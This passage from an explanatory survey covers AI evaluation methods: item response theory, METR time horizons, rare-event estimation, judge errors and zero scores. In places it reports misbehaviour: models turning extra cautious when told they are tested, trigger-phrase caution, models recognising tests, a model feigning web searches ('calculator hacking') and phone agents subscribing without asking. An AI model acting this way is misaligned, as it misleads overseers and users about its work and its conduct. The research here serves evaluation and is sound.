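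Keeping only the hardest items is a cruder remedy. Scores on a fixed, harder version of MMLU fluctuated about four times as much as scores on an adaptive test of the same length, probably because the fixed version was too hard for the early checkpoints.

Adaptive selection also avoids most items with wrong answer keys. Strong models tend to do no better than weak ones on these items, so the items have low discrimination and the software rarely picks them. In 100-item samples of MMLU, random selection included an average of 0.75 mislabelled items, and adaptive selection included 0.01.

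In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to tests that mostly measure propensity. They collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and counted the safe response as correct, so a high "ability" on a refusal benchmark means that the model refuses readily. About ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's score on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The error was 18 to 34 percent lower than with ten random prompts, and the rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks.

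The advantage again shrank as the test got longer. With 50 prompts, choosing prompts at random did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when each item takes a lot of time or labor, as with agent tasks that can take hours and need a human expert to grade them, and less useful for refusal prompts, which take almost none.

Ten prompts can reproduce a benchmark's score because a statistical model fitted to other language models' results estimates the rest. But they can't replace the 3,000 harmless answers a tester needs to show that a harm rate is below 0.1 percent, and they can't distinguish two models whose answers to the full benchmark are identical.

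### What the model assumes

The two-parameter model describes each test-taker with a single number. That may be enough within one benchmark, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it is not enough across all eight. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, because a model that refuses everything fails the harmless requests. If a tester pooled these prompts, her software would have no single scale of difficulty to work with. The researchers needed three abilities, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, to explain 77 percent of the variation between models.

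Item estimates are also unreliable when few models are tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28 percent of the discrimination measured in the first, since many had looked good partly by luck. Pulling extreme estimates toward typical values before choosing the items raised the figure to 68 percent.

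A fitted statistical model can expose suspicious patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. The same researchers tested this check by telling language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary models, the check caught 90 percent of runs in which the model was extra cautious in only one category of harm, and 97 percent of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. It caught only 35 percent of runs in which the model was extra cautious on every prompt, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a naturally strict one. Comparing the model's ability estimates with earlier ones caught 84 percent of these runs, but this works only if the model was tested before its behaviour changed.

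### When the pool has no suitable item

An adaptive test can only use the items in its pool. Suppose the hardest item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, and a model has an ability of 4. The model would pass that item 99.8 percent of the time. The tester would need about 100 such items to learn as much about the model's ability as from one item of difficulty 4.

The tester also needs to know how hard the items are. If every model in the data fails an item, a higher difficulty estimate always fits the failures slightly better, so the estimate increases without limit. An item that every model passes has the same problem in the other direction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting.

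Hofmann and colleagues' method keeps the estimates finite, but in effect it assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved. A new model better than all of them would soon reach these items, and the software could not distinguish items just beyond the old models from items far beyond them. The scale is therefore least reliable for the newest models, which are usually the ones people most want to compare. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the statistical model regularly with results from newer language models.

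In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) measured how many items are informative at different ability levels, using 12 models and 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The table below shows the share of items with almost no information (less than 0.0001).

| Reference ability among the 12 models | Items with almost no information |
|---|---|
| Weakest | 70.2% |
| 25th percentile | 20.9% |
| Median | 44.4% |
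| 75th percentile | 63.4% |
| Strongest | 88.0% |

If the difficulty estimates are right, nearly nine in ten items gave almost no information about the strongest model. But each estimate was based on at most 12 models' answers, and the calculation treated it as exact. When Mandujano Reyes allowed for uncertainty in the difficulties, the share of items with almost no information fell to 9.3 percent for the weakest model and 6.5 percent for the strongest. The shares fell because the new calculation includes the possibility that some items were closer to the right difficulty for those models than the first estimates implied.

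Treating rough estimates as exact can make a selected test worse than a random one. When the estimates were treated as exact, the 200 most informative items gave a ranking that correlated at 0.53 with the full ranking, against 0.88 for 200 random items. Allowing for uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.77, but neither method reliably beat random selection at any test length. The comparison favors random samples because the "true" ranking came from the same fitted model and items, but it doesn't support careful selection either.

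### Linking an old test to a new one

When a pool runs out of hard items, its owner can add more. Scores on the new test must be linked to scores on the old one, because the scale in item response theory has no natural zero or unit. If statisticians set the models' average score to 0 on each test, a stronger generation of models will also average 0.

Linking items, which appear unchanged in both tests, connect the two scales. Suppose three of them have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale, and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 on a new scale fitted to newer models. The items are the same, so the scale must have shifted by 1.5. A model with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale has an ability of 2 on the old one. If the spacing between the items had also changed, the statistician would stretch or shrink the new scale before shifting it.

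A linking item can spoil the connection if it leaks into training data. If the new models have memorized the hardest of the three, and its estimated difficulty is therefore −1.5 instead of 0.5, the average shift becomes 2.2 and every new model appears 0.7 units better than it is. With many linking items, the statistician can spot one whose difficulty has shifted differently from the rest.

Floor and ceiling effects can also damage the link between tests. If nearly all old models fail a linking item and nearly all new ones pass it, neither group's results give a good estimate of its difficulty. Test owners therefore need to introduce harder items while the old test still works. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links tests through shared models instead of shared items. Its method has a similar weakness, because those models must score away from the floor and ceiling on each test.

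### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty in human working time, a unit that keeps its meaning when the models change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, has a model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t).

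The model's time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of five hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. It doesn't mean the model can work alone for five hours, since the method doesn't account for how long the model takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treat time horizons as an application of item response theory in which the time a task takes humans stands in for its difficulty. They checked whether human time is a good proxy by estimating the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from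 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether the relationship has another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than those in the suite.

They also found that when a model ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. A standard statistical model that treats runs as independent predicted about 60 percent. Repeating a task is therefore a poor substitute for adding a new one of suitable difficulty.

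When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for existing models changed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR kept 102 of the 170 old tasks unchanged, revised 53, dropped 15 and added 73. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties. If METR had not re-estimated the same models, readers could have mistaken part of this change for faster progress.

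The new suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the uncertainty in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, with the upper bound falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the human time for the others.

Within weeks the suite was again too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated and did not take the exact figure literally. Later in March, METR (2026) reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, and earlier models' by less.

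Errors in the human times affect the length of a horizon more than its growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of accounting for these errors, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. The published data aren't enough to check this.

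### The supply of hard tasks

METR's November 2026 update extended the scale again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, it will take about a year to reach the longest tasks in a suite where those tasks are eight times the current horizon, and the suite's estimates will become imprecise well before then.

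Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Very long tasks are hard to place on the scale. Having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work and cost $640,000 at $200 an hour, and a failed attempt gives no completion time. A tester can estimate the time instead, but any error carries over into the time horizon.

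Open-ended tasks are hard to grade. In one such task from METR, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, so for now models can't take over supplying harder tests. The number of useful designs is also at a floor, so it can't show whether newer models are getting closer to producing one, though graded scores might.

A hard task can also go from too difficult to too easy without ever being informative. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. On the hardest range, one OpenAI model never succeeded, and its successor succeeded in every completed run.

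In item response theory terms, the range behaved like a single item with very high discrimination. It separated the two models sharply, but its pass rate couldn't show how close the first model had come to succeeding. To measure progress between such results, testers need ranges of intermediate difficulty or a record of how far each model got.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

One way to get hard questions is to keep only those that current models answer wrongly. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried candidate questions on several leading models and generally sent them to human reviewers only if the models failed. The leading models of early 2025 scored below 10 percent on the finished exam.

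Scores can rise from such a floor even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a model can't answer 400 of 1,000 candidate questions and gets each of the other 600 right 95 percent of the time. Removing the questions it gets right on a single attempt leaves about 430, on which its score is zero. About 30 of those are questions it usually gets right but happened to miss, so if it takes the test again, it will score about 7 percent.

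A different model of equal ability would score higher still, because the filter targeted the first model's weaknesses. If it can answer 50 of the 400 questions the first model fails, and fails 50 that the first model can answer, it will score about 17 percent. Scores also vary through sampling error. On 2,500 questions, a model with a true score of 4 percent has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a one-point lead over a similar model is less than two standard errors of the difference. Phan and colleagues warned against treating small changes near zero as progress.

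The filter also raises the share of faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. If 5 percent of the candidate questions had wrong keys and models could answer 80 percent of the rest, about 21 percent of the surviving questions would be faulty. This may be one reason auditors later reported major flaws in more than a quarter of the exam questions they checked.

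The best models now score well above the floor, and the exam has a low saturation index. Developers of similar tests could avoid much of the early confusion by trying each question several times before keeping it. They could also rerun the filtering models on the finished test and use those scores, instead of zero, as the baseline for measuring progress.

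## The view that rare behaviour needs a different way of sampling

An item is most informative when a model has an even chance of passing it, but there may be no such items for a behaviour that developers have trained the model to avoid. If a model misbehaves once in a million uses, almost every realistic prompt gives the same harmless result. Some researchers treat this rate as real but too low to measure by plain sampling. They have borrowed methods that engineers use to estimate how often a structure will fail without waiting for failures to happen.

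Such small rates matter because so many people use these models. A rate of one in a million means about a thousand incidents in a billion uses. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three million prompts without an incident to show that the rate is no higher than that. Measuring it to within 10 percent would take about 100 million prompts. A tester who sees no incidents in a few hundred prompts can't tell whether the rate is one in a million or one in ten thousand.

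A model's answers vary because users send different prompts, and because a model that picks its words at random can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the second kind of variation by putting 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, an automated judge found harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled per request, the judge found at least one harmful answer for 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

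### Importance sampling

One remedy is to run the test on a distribution in which the event is common, then correct for the distortion. This is importance sampling. If a prompt x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, an event on that prompt counts not as 1 but as its weight,

w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The estimated rate is the sum of these weights over all observed events, divided by the number of prompts.

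Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks about medicine doses, and a model gives dangerous answers to 20 percent of these prompts and to no others. The true rate is 0.002 percent. A thousand ordinary prompts would probably include no dose questions, so the tester builds a test in which 500 of the 1,000 prompts are about doses. Each dose prompt is weighted by its ordinary frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The model gives dangerous answers to about 100 of them, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, matching the true rate. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 5.6 million prompts to be as precise.

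A few huge weights can ruin the estimate. The other 500 prompts represent nearly all real use, so each has a weight of about 2, or 10,000 times that of a dose question. Suppose the model also gives dangerous answers to 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts, which makes the true rate 0.003 percent. In 99.5 percent of test runs, none of the 500 produces a dangerous answer. The estimate then stays near 0.002 percent, a third too low, and its error bar is too narrow to include the true rate. In the remaining 0.5 percent of runs, a single dangerous answer adds 2/1,000 and the estimate jumps to 0.2 percent, 67 times the true rate. These errors cancel out only when the estimate is averaged over many runs.

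Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, first formulated the general problem for language models. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers that always chose the most probable next token, so only the prompts were random. The prompts were random strings of tokens and came in eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The behaviour being measured was the production of a particular token. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through each model. They then chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls.

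Importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton tried two versions, both of which used the model's gradients to find prompts likely to produce the target token. The better version for each model size was typically wrong by a factor of four to six, compared with 13 to 14 for giving every token the same estimate. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a tester could expect, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true rates, which a tester wouldn't normally have.

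Importance sampling also requires finding at least one example of the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it is easy to calculate how likely a random input is to give it. They therefore tried another method that doesn't need an example. It splits the model's internal state on each prompt into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, which turns 65,000 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of seven to nine.

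Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from much larger models. For each request, they drew answers from an altered version of the model that gave harmful answers more often. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 1,000 weighted answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

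The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had found nothing, so it tested the method only down to about 1 in 10,000. The paper also includes estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling can't feasibly check. Outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models because it requires access to the model's weights.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

If a behaviour comes in degrees, a tester can estimate the chance of a severe case in steps. That chance equals the chance of a mild case, times the chance that a mild case is also moderate, times the chance that a moderate case is also severe. Each of the three factors can be large enough to measure with an ordinary sample.

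*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) uses this idea in a method called RareTrap. One behaviour it measures is giving an answer of 20,000 tokens or more. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and finds the length that the longest tenth of the answers reached. It keeps the 100 prompts that produced those answers and makes small random changes to them to get 900 more. If a change brings the answer below that length, RareTrap rejects it and counts the old prompt again. The longest tenth of the new set then determines the next length, and the process repeats until at least a tenth of a set reaches 20,000 tokens.

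With three completed stages at 0.1 and a final share of 0.2, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002.

At that rate, direct sampling needs about 5,000 calls for each expected event. RareTrap uses 3,700 calls in total and ends with about 200 examples, although many are variations on one another, so together they carry less information than 200 independent examples would. Each time the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, RareTrap needs only 900 more calls, while direct sampling needs ten times as many.

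The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort show the stages.

| Stage | Length reached (tokens) | Share of the set reaching it | Running estimate | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,719 | 10% | 0.01 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% | 0.001 | 2,800 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.000335 | 3,700 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3 percent of the same kind of prompt, usually by using its whole budget on hidden reasoning. Among ten open-weight models, the rate ranged from 0.13 to 100 percent. The 40 tests on open-weight models also covered extreme repetition. In 16 of them, the tested behaviour was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough.

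Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95 percent interval from direct sampling. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

The method depends on measurable stages leading up to the rare behaviour. Answer length provides them, because an answer has to pass 1,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000. But an agent either leaks a password or doesn't, and if a near miss looks the same as a harmless run, there are no stages to use.

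### Scoring estimates of very small rates

When a true rate is one in a million, estimates of zero and two in a million are equally far from it in absolute terms, but the zero is usually the more dangerous mistake. Wu and Hilton's main measure of error therefore used the ratio r of the true rate to the estimate:

r − ln(r) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, and one ten times too high has an error of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, so the researchers had to adjust the estimates before scoring them.

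Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, changed the measure so that an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty, and added a setting for how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They then repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison without the adjustment and added a new method that applies the splitting idea to a model's internal states.

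Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination did best because its estimates tended to be too high. The choice of method therefore depends on which error is worse for the tester.

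The "true" rates in this benchmark are also uncertain. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four events, so the standard error is about 48 percent of the reference rate.

### Extrapolating from the largest observed values

Another approach is to forecast events that the test never produced. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. Even a query that seems not to produce the behaviour usually has a small chance of doing so. They convert each probability P to a score, −log(−log P), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is among the queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, suggests that these points lie close to a straight line. Extending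 the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is 1.5.

| Number of queries | Logarithm of highest probability | Highest probability | Source |
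|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 464 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

Small measurement errors grow along the line. If the second measurement had been 1 in 30,000, the last forecast would have been 1 in 311, so a threefold change in that measurement changes the forecast fivefold.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling and judging answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor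 of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. The method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve underestimated 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method.

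In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the most effective query would succeed in more than half of attempts 75 percent of the time.

### Prompt distributions and irregular tails

These estimates hold only for the prompts the tester assumed. RareTrap's prompts are strings of 40 tokens chosen at random from a small language model's vocabulary, in a way that depends on how that model represents the tokens. When Eshra and colleagues switched to a different small model, the estimated rate of extreme repetition in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5 percent to 0.09 percent. They present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as forecasts of what users will see.

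Natural prompts have a similar problem, because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the rewording most likely to produce one. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

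They also used estimates from 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the remaining 70 percent, with good results. But the random split put versions of the same requests in both groups, and the second group was only a little more than twice as large. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the predictions would hold for new topics or much larger numbers of queries.

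Extrapolation also assumes that the tail is regular. Suppose a model always misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and one prompt in a million contains it. A sample of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the phrase, leaving no trace of it in the ten highest scores. The forecast could be accurate for every other kind of failure and still miss this one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to reveal the extreme tail. They didn't test what happens when users change their queries after release.

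Wu and Hilton consider a harder case, a model that behaves well only when it sees signs of a test. They suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a distribution of prompts wide enough that every possible real prompt has some chance of appearing. This would work only if catastrophe were defined so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident. Otherwise, harmless accidents on strange prompts could account for the whole estimate.

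### When the judge errs more often than the model

For most kinds of misbehaviour, testers use a language model as the judge. Suppose the true rate of bad answers is 0.01 percent, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 0.1 percent of the good ones. In a million answers, it would flag 100 bad ones and about 1,000 good ones. The measured rate would be about 0.11 percent, 11 times the true rate, and about ten out of every eleven flags would be false.

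Collecting more answers, or sampling them more cleverly, makes the measured rate more precise but does not correct it. If the developer eliminated the behaviour completely, the measured rate would fall only from 0.11 to 0.10 percent. A tester would need about 1.6 million answers from each version of the model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop.

A tester who knows the judge's false-positive rate f and the share s of bad answers it catches can correct the result:

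true rate = (measured rate − f)/(s − f).

In the example, this gives the correct rate of 0.01 percent. But a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.11 percent would produce the same measurement from a model that never misbehaved. To measure f with a standard error of a fifth of the true rate, the tester would need about 2.5 million answers already known to be good. Having people check the 1,100 flagged answers takes much less work, though it won't find bad answers that the judge missed.

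False positives can distort the estimate even more in importance sampling. In the medicine example, a judge with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would wrongly flag at least one of the 500 ordinary prompts in 39 percent of runs. Each false flag has a weight of about 2 and would make the estimate roughly 100 times too high.

Angell and colleagues list judge errors as a limitation. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if every answer were harmless. Their judge must have made fewer such errors on Olmo's answers, since it flagged something for only 17.9 percent of requests. How much of Llama's 74 percent came from errors can't be determined from the published totals. RareTrap avoids the problem by measuring length and repetition, which a program can count.

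### Simulating deployment from real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) choose realistic prompts over the ability to measure extremely rare events. They take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

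The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Across three of those releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84 percent of the time.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that every rate would stay the same would probably also have given a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, where the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, the simulation did no better overall than that assumption, though it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The comparison also can't reveal errors in the grader,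 since the same grader produced both the predicted and observed rates, and its false positives would make them more alike.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments. Without it, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

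The simulation has a clear advantage when models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from conventional evaluations, 5.4 percent of real conversations, and a similar share of simulated ones. Outside researchers can apply the method to WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, but the forecasts are less accurate. They were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

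The simulation samples conversations at random, so it can easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, which would amount to importance sampling with real prompts. Even then, the simulation could miss failures that depend on a new model's new abilities, because users of the old model had no reason to make requests that needed those abilities.

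## Can a true zero be told from a test that would miss the behaviour?

Methods for estimating rare behaviour assume that the behaviour happens at some small rate. A tester who has seen no cases in 200 prompts can't be sure that it happens at all. The model may never show the behaviour, or the test may be unable to detect it, and either would give a score of zero.

People who hold the five views tend to explain a zero differently. Those who treat it as a result usually conclude that the model behaves well. Critics of scoring rules suspect the grader. Psychometricians suspect that the tasks were too hard for the model to reach the point where it could misbehave, and researchers who study rare events suspect that the sample was too small. Those who would retire the test have little need to know the cause, since the test can't rank models either way. But each cause would have other effects besides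 the zero, so a tester can check them one at a time.

| Cause of the zero | What else should be true | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't do it | The zero survives all the checks below | None of its own |
| The model can't do it | It also fails harmless tasks that need the same steps | Give it those tasks |
| It had no opportunity | Few transcripts reach a point where it could misbehave | Count the opportunities |
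| The grader missed it | The transcripts contain cases that the grader passed | Read transcripts and plant known cases |
| The model recognised the test | The rate is higher on prompts it takes for real use | Compare with realistic prompts |
| The sample was too small | Cases appear as the tester adds prompts | Calculate the upper bound, then enlarge the sample |

A tester can conclude that a zero score is a true zero only by ruling out the other explanations, and even then she has only an upper bound on the rate for the kind of prompt she tested.

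### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. Suppose patients on a new antidepressant improve as much as patients on an established one. Either both drugs worked or neither did in this trial, perhaps because many patients didn't take their pills. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish a drug that works from one that works less well or not at all. Finding a difference shows that a trial has assay sensitivity, but a trial that finds none usually doesn't show that it could have detected one. The same is true of a safety test that finds no misbehaviour.

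The guideline accepts indirect evidence if similar trials have regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones and the new trial ran in much the same way. Depression trials don't meet the first condition. Antidepressants work, but well-run trials often fail to show that they beat a placebo, so matching an established antidepressant is weak evidence that a new drug works. A more direct solution is to give some patients the established drug and others a placebo within the same trial. If the established drug does better than the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effective drug. In language model testing, a model known to misbehave can serve the same purpose as the established drug.

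Several faults listed in the guideline have close counterparts in model evaluation. If patients would have recovered anyway, a drug has no room to help, which is a ceiling effect. A trial can't show whether a drug treats a disease that its patients don't have, just as a test can't show whether a model would leak a password that it never received.

The FDA also warns that a company trying to show no difference has less reason to prevent sloppy work. Such errors usually hurt a company that wants to show a difference, because they hide the drug's effect. A developer hoping for a score of zero on a safety test also has less reason to prevent errors, since broken prompts, clumsy tools and a weak grader all tend to lower the score.

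### Conditions set before the results

Psychologists have built a similar check into scientific publishing. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes a format that two journals proposed in 2012 and began to offer in 2013. Reviewers judge the question and methods before the researchers collect their data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. Such a journal will publish many null results; one analysis cited in the paper found them about five times as common in Registered Reports as in ordinary articles. The journal therefore needs a way to recognise null results from studies that had no chance of finding an effect.

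Outcome-neutral conditions are conditions the data must meet whether or not the hypothesis is true. The journal BMC Biology gives positive controls and the absence of floor or ceiling effects as examples. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) asks reviewers of the finished paper to judge whether the data met the conditions they had approved.

A model tester could do the same before running a deception test. She could require, for example, that the model attempt at least 80 percent of the tasks, that the grader catch at least 90 percent of planted lies, and that a comparison model score between 10 and 90 percent. If the data failed any of these conditions, she would report an invalid test rather than a score of zero. Setting the conditions in advance matters because people look harder for faults in a result they dislike.

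### Agents that fail to act

A phone agent that can't find the payment button won't make an unauthorised payment. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such failures make agents look safe. They collected 700 moments from real app use at which the next action matters. In one, the user has asked for a song and the app shows a paid subscription page. The agent can take the safe action (asking the user), the unsafe one (subscribing), or neither, for example by tapping somewhere irrelevant.

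They tested eight agents, mainly on the 684 cases that a program could score. They also reported results for 102 harder cases, in which the safe and unsafe actions are taps on clearly separate parts of the screen. The last column below gives unsafe actions as a share of all actions that were either safe or unsafe.

| Agent | Cases | Safe | Unsafe | No relevant action | Unsafe share of relevant actions |
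|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 684 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 12% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 684 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 684 | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 80% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 102 | 38.2% | 20.6% | 41.2% | 35% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 102 | 0% | 0% | 100% | undefined |

When they took a relevant action, AutoGLM was nearly three times as likely as Opus 4.6 to choose the unsafe one. Counting only harmful outcomes would make the two look about equally safe, because 90.5 percent of AutoGLM's outcomes and 92.1 percent of Opus 4.6's were harmless.

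AutoGLM took neither safe nor unsafe actions in 102 attempts at the harder cases. The tester therefore had no usable trials and could draw no conclusion about AutoGLM's choices, even though the 3/n rule would put its rate of unsafe actions below about 3 percent.

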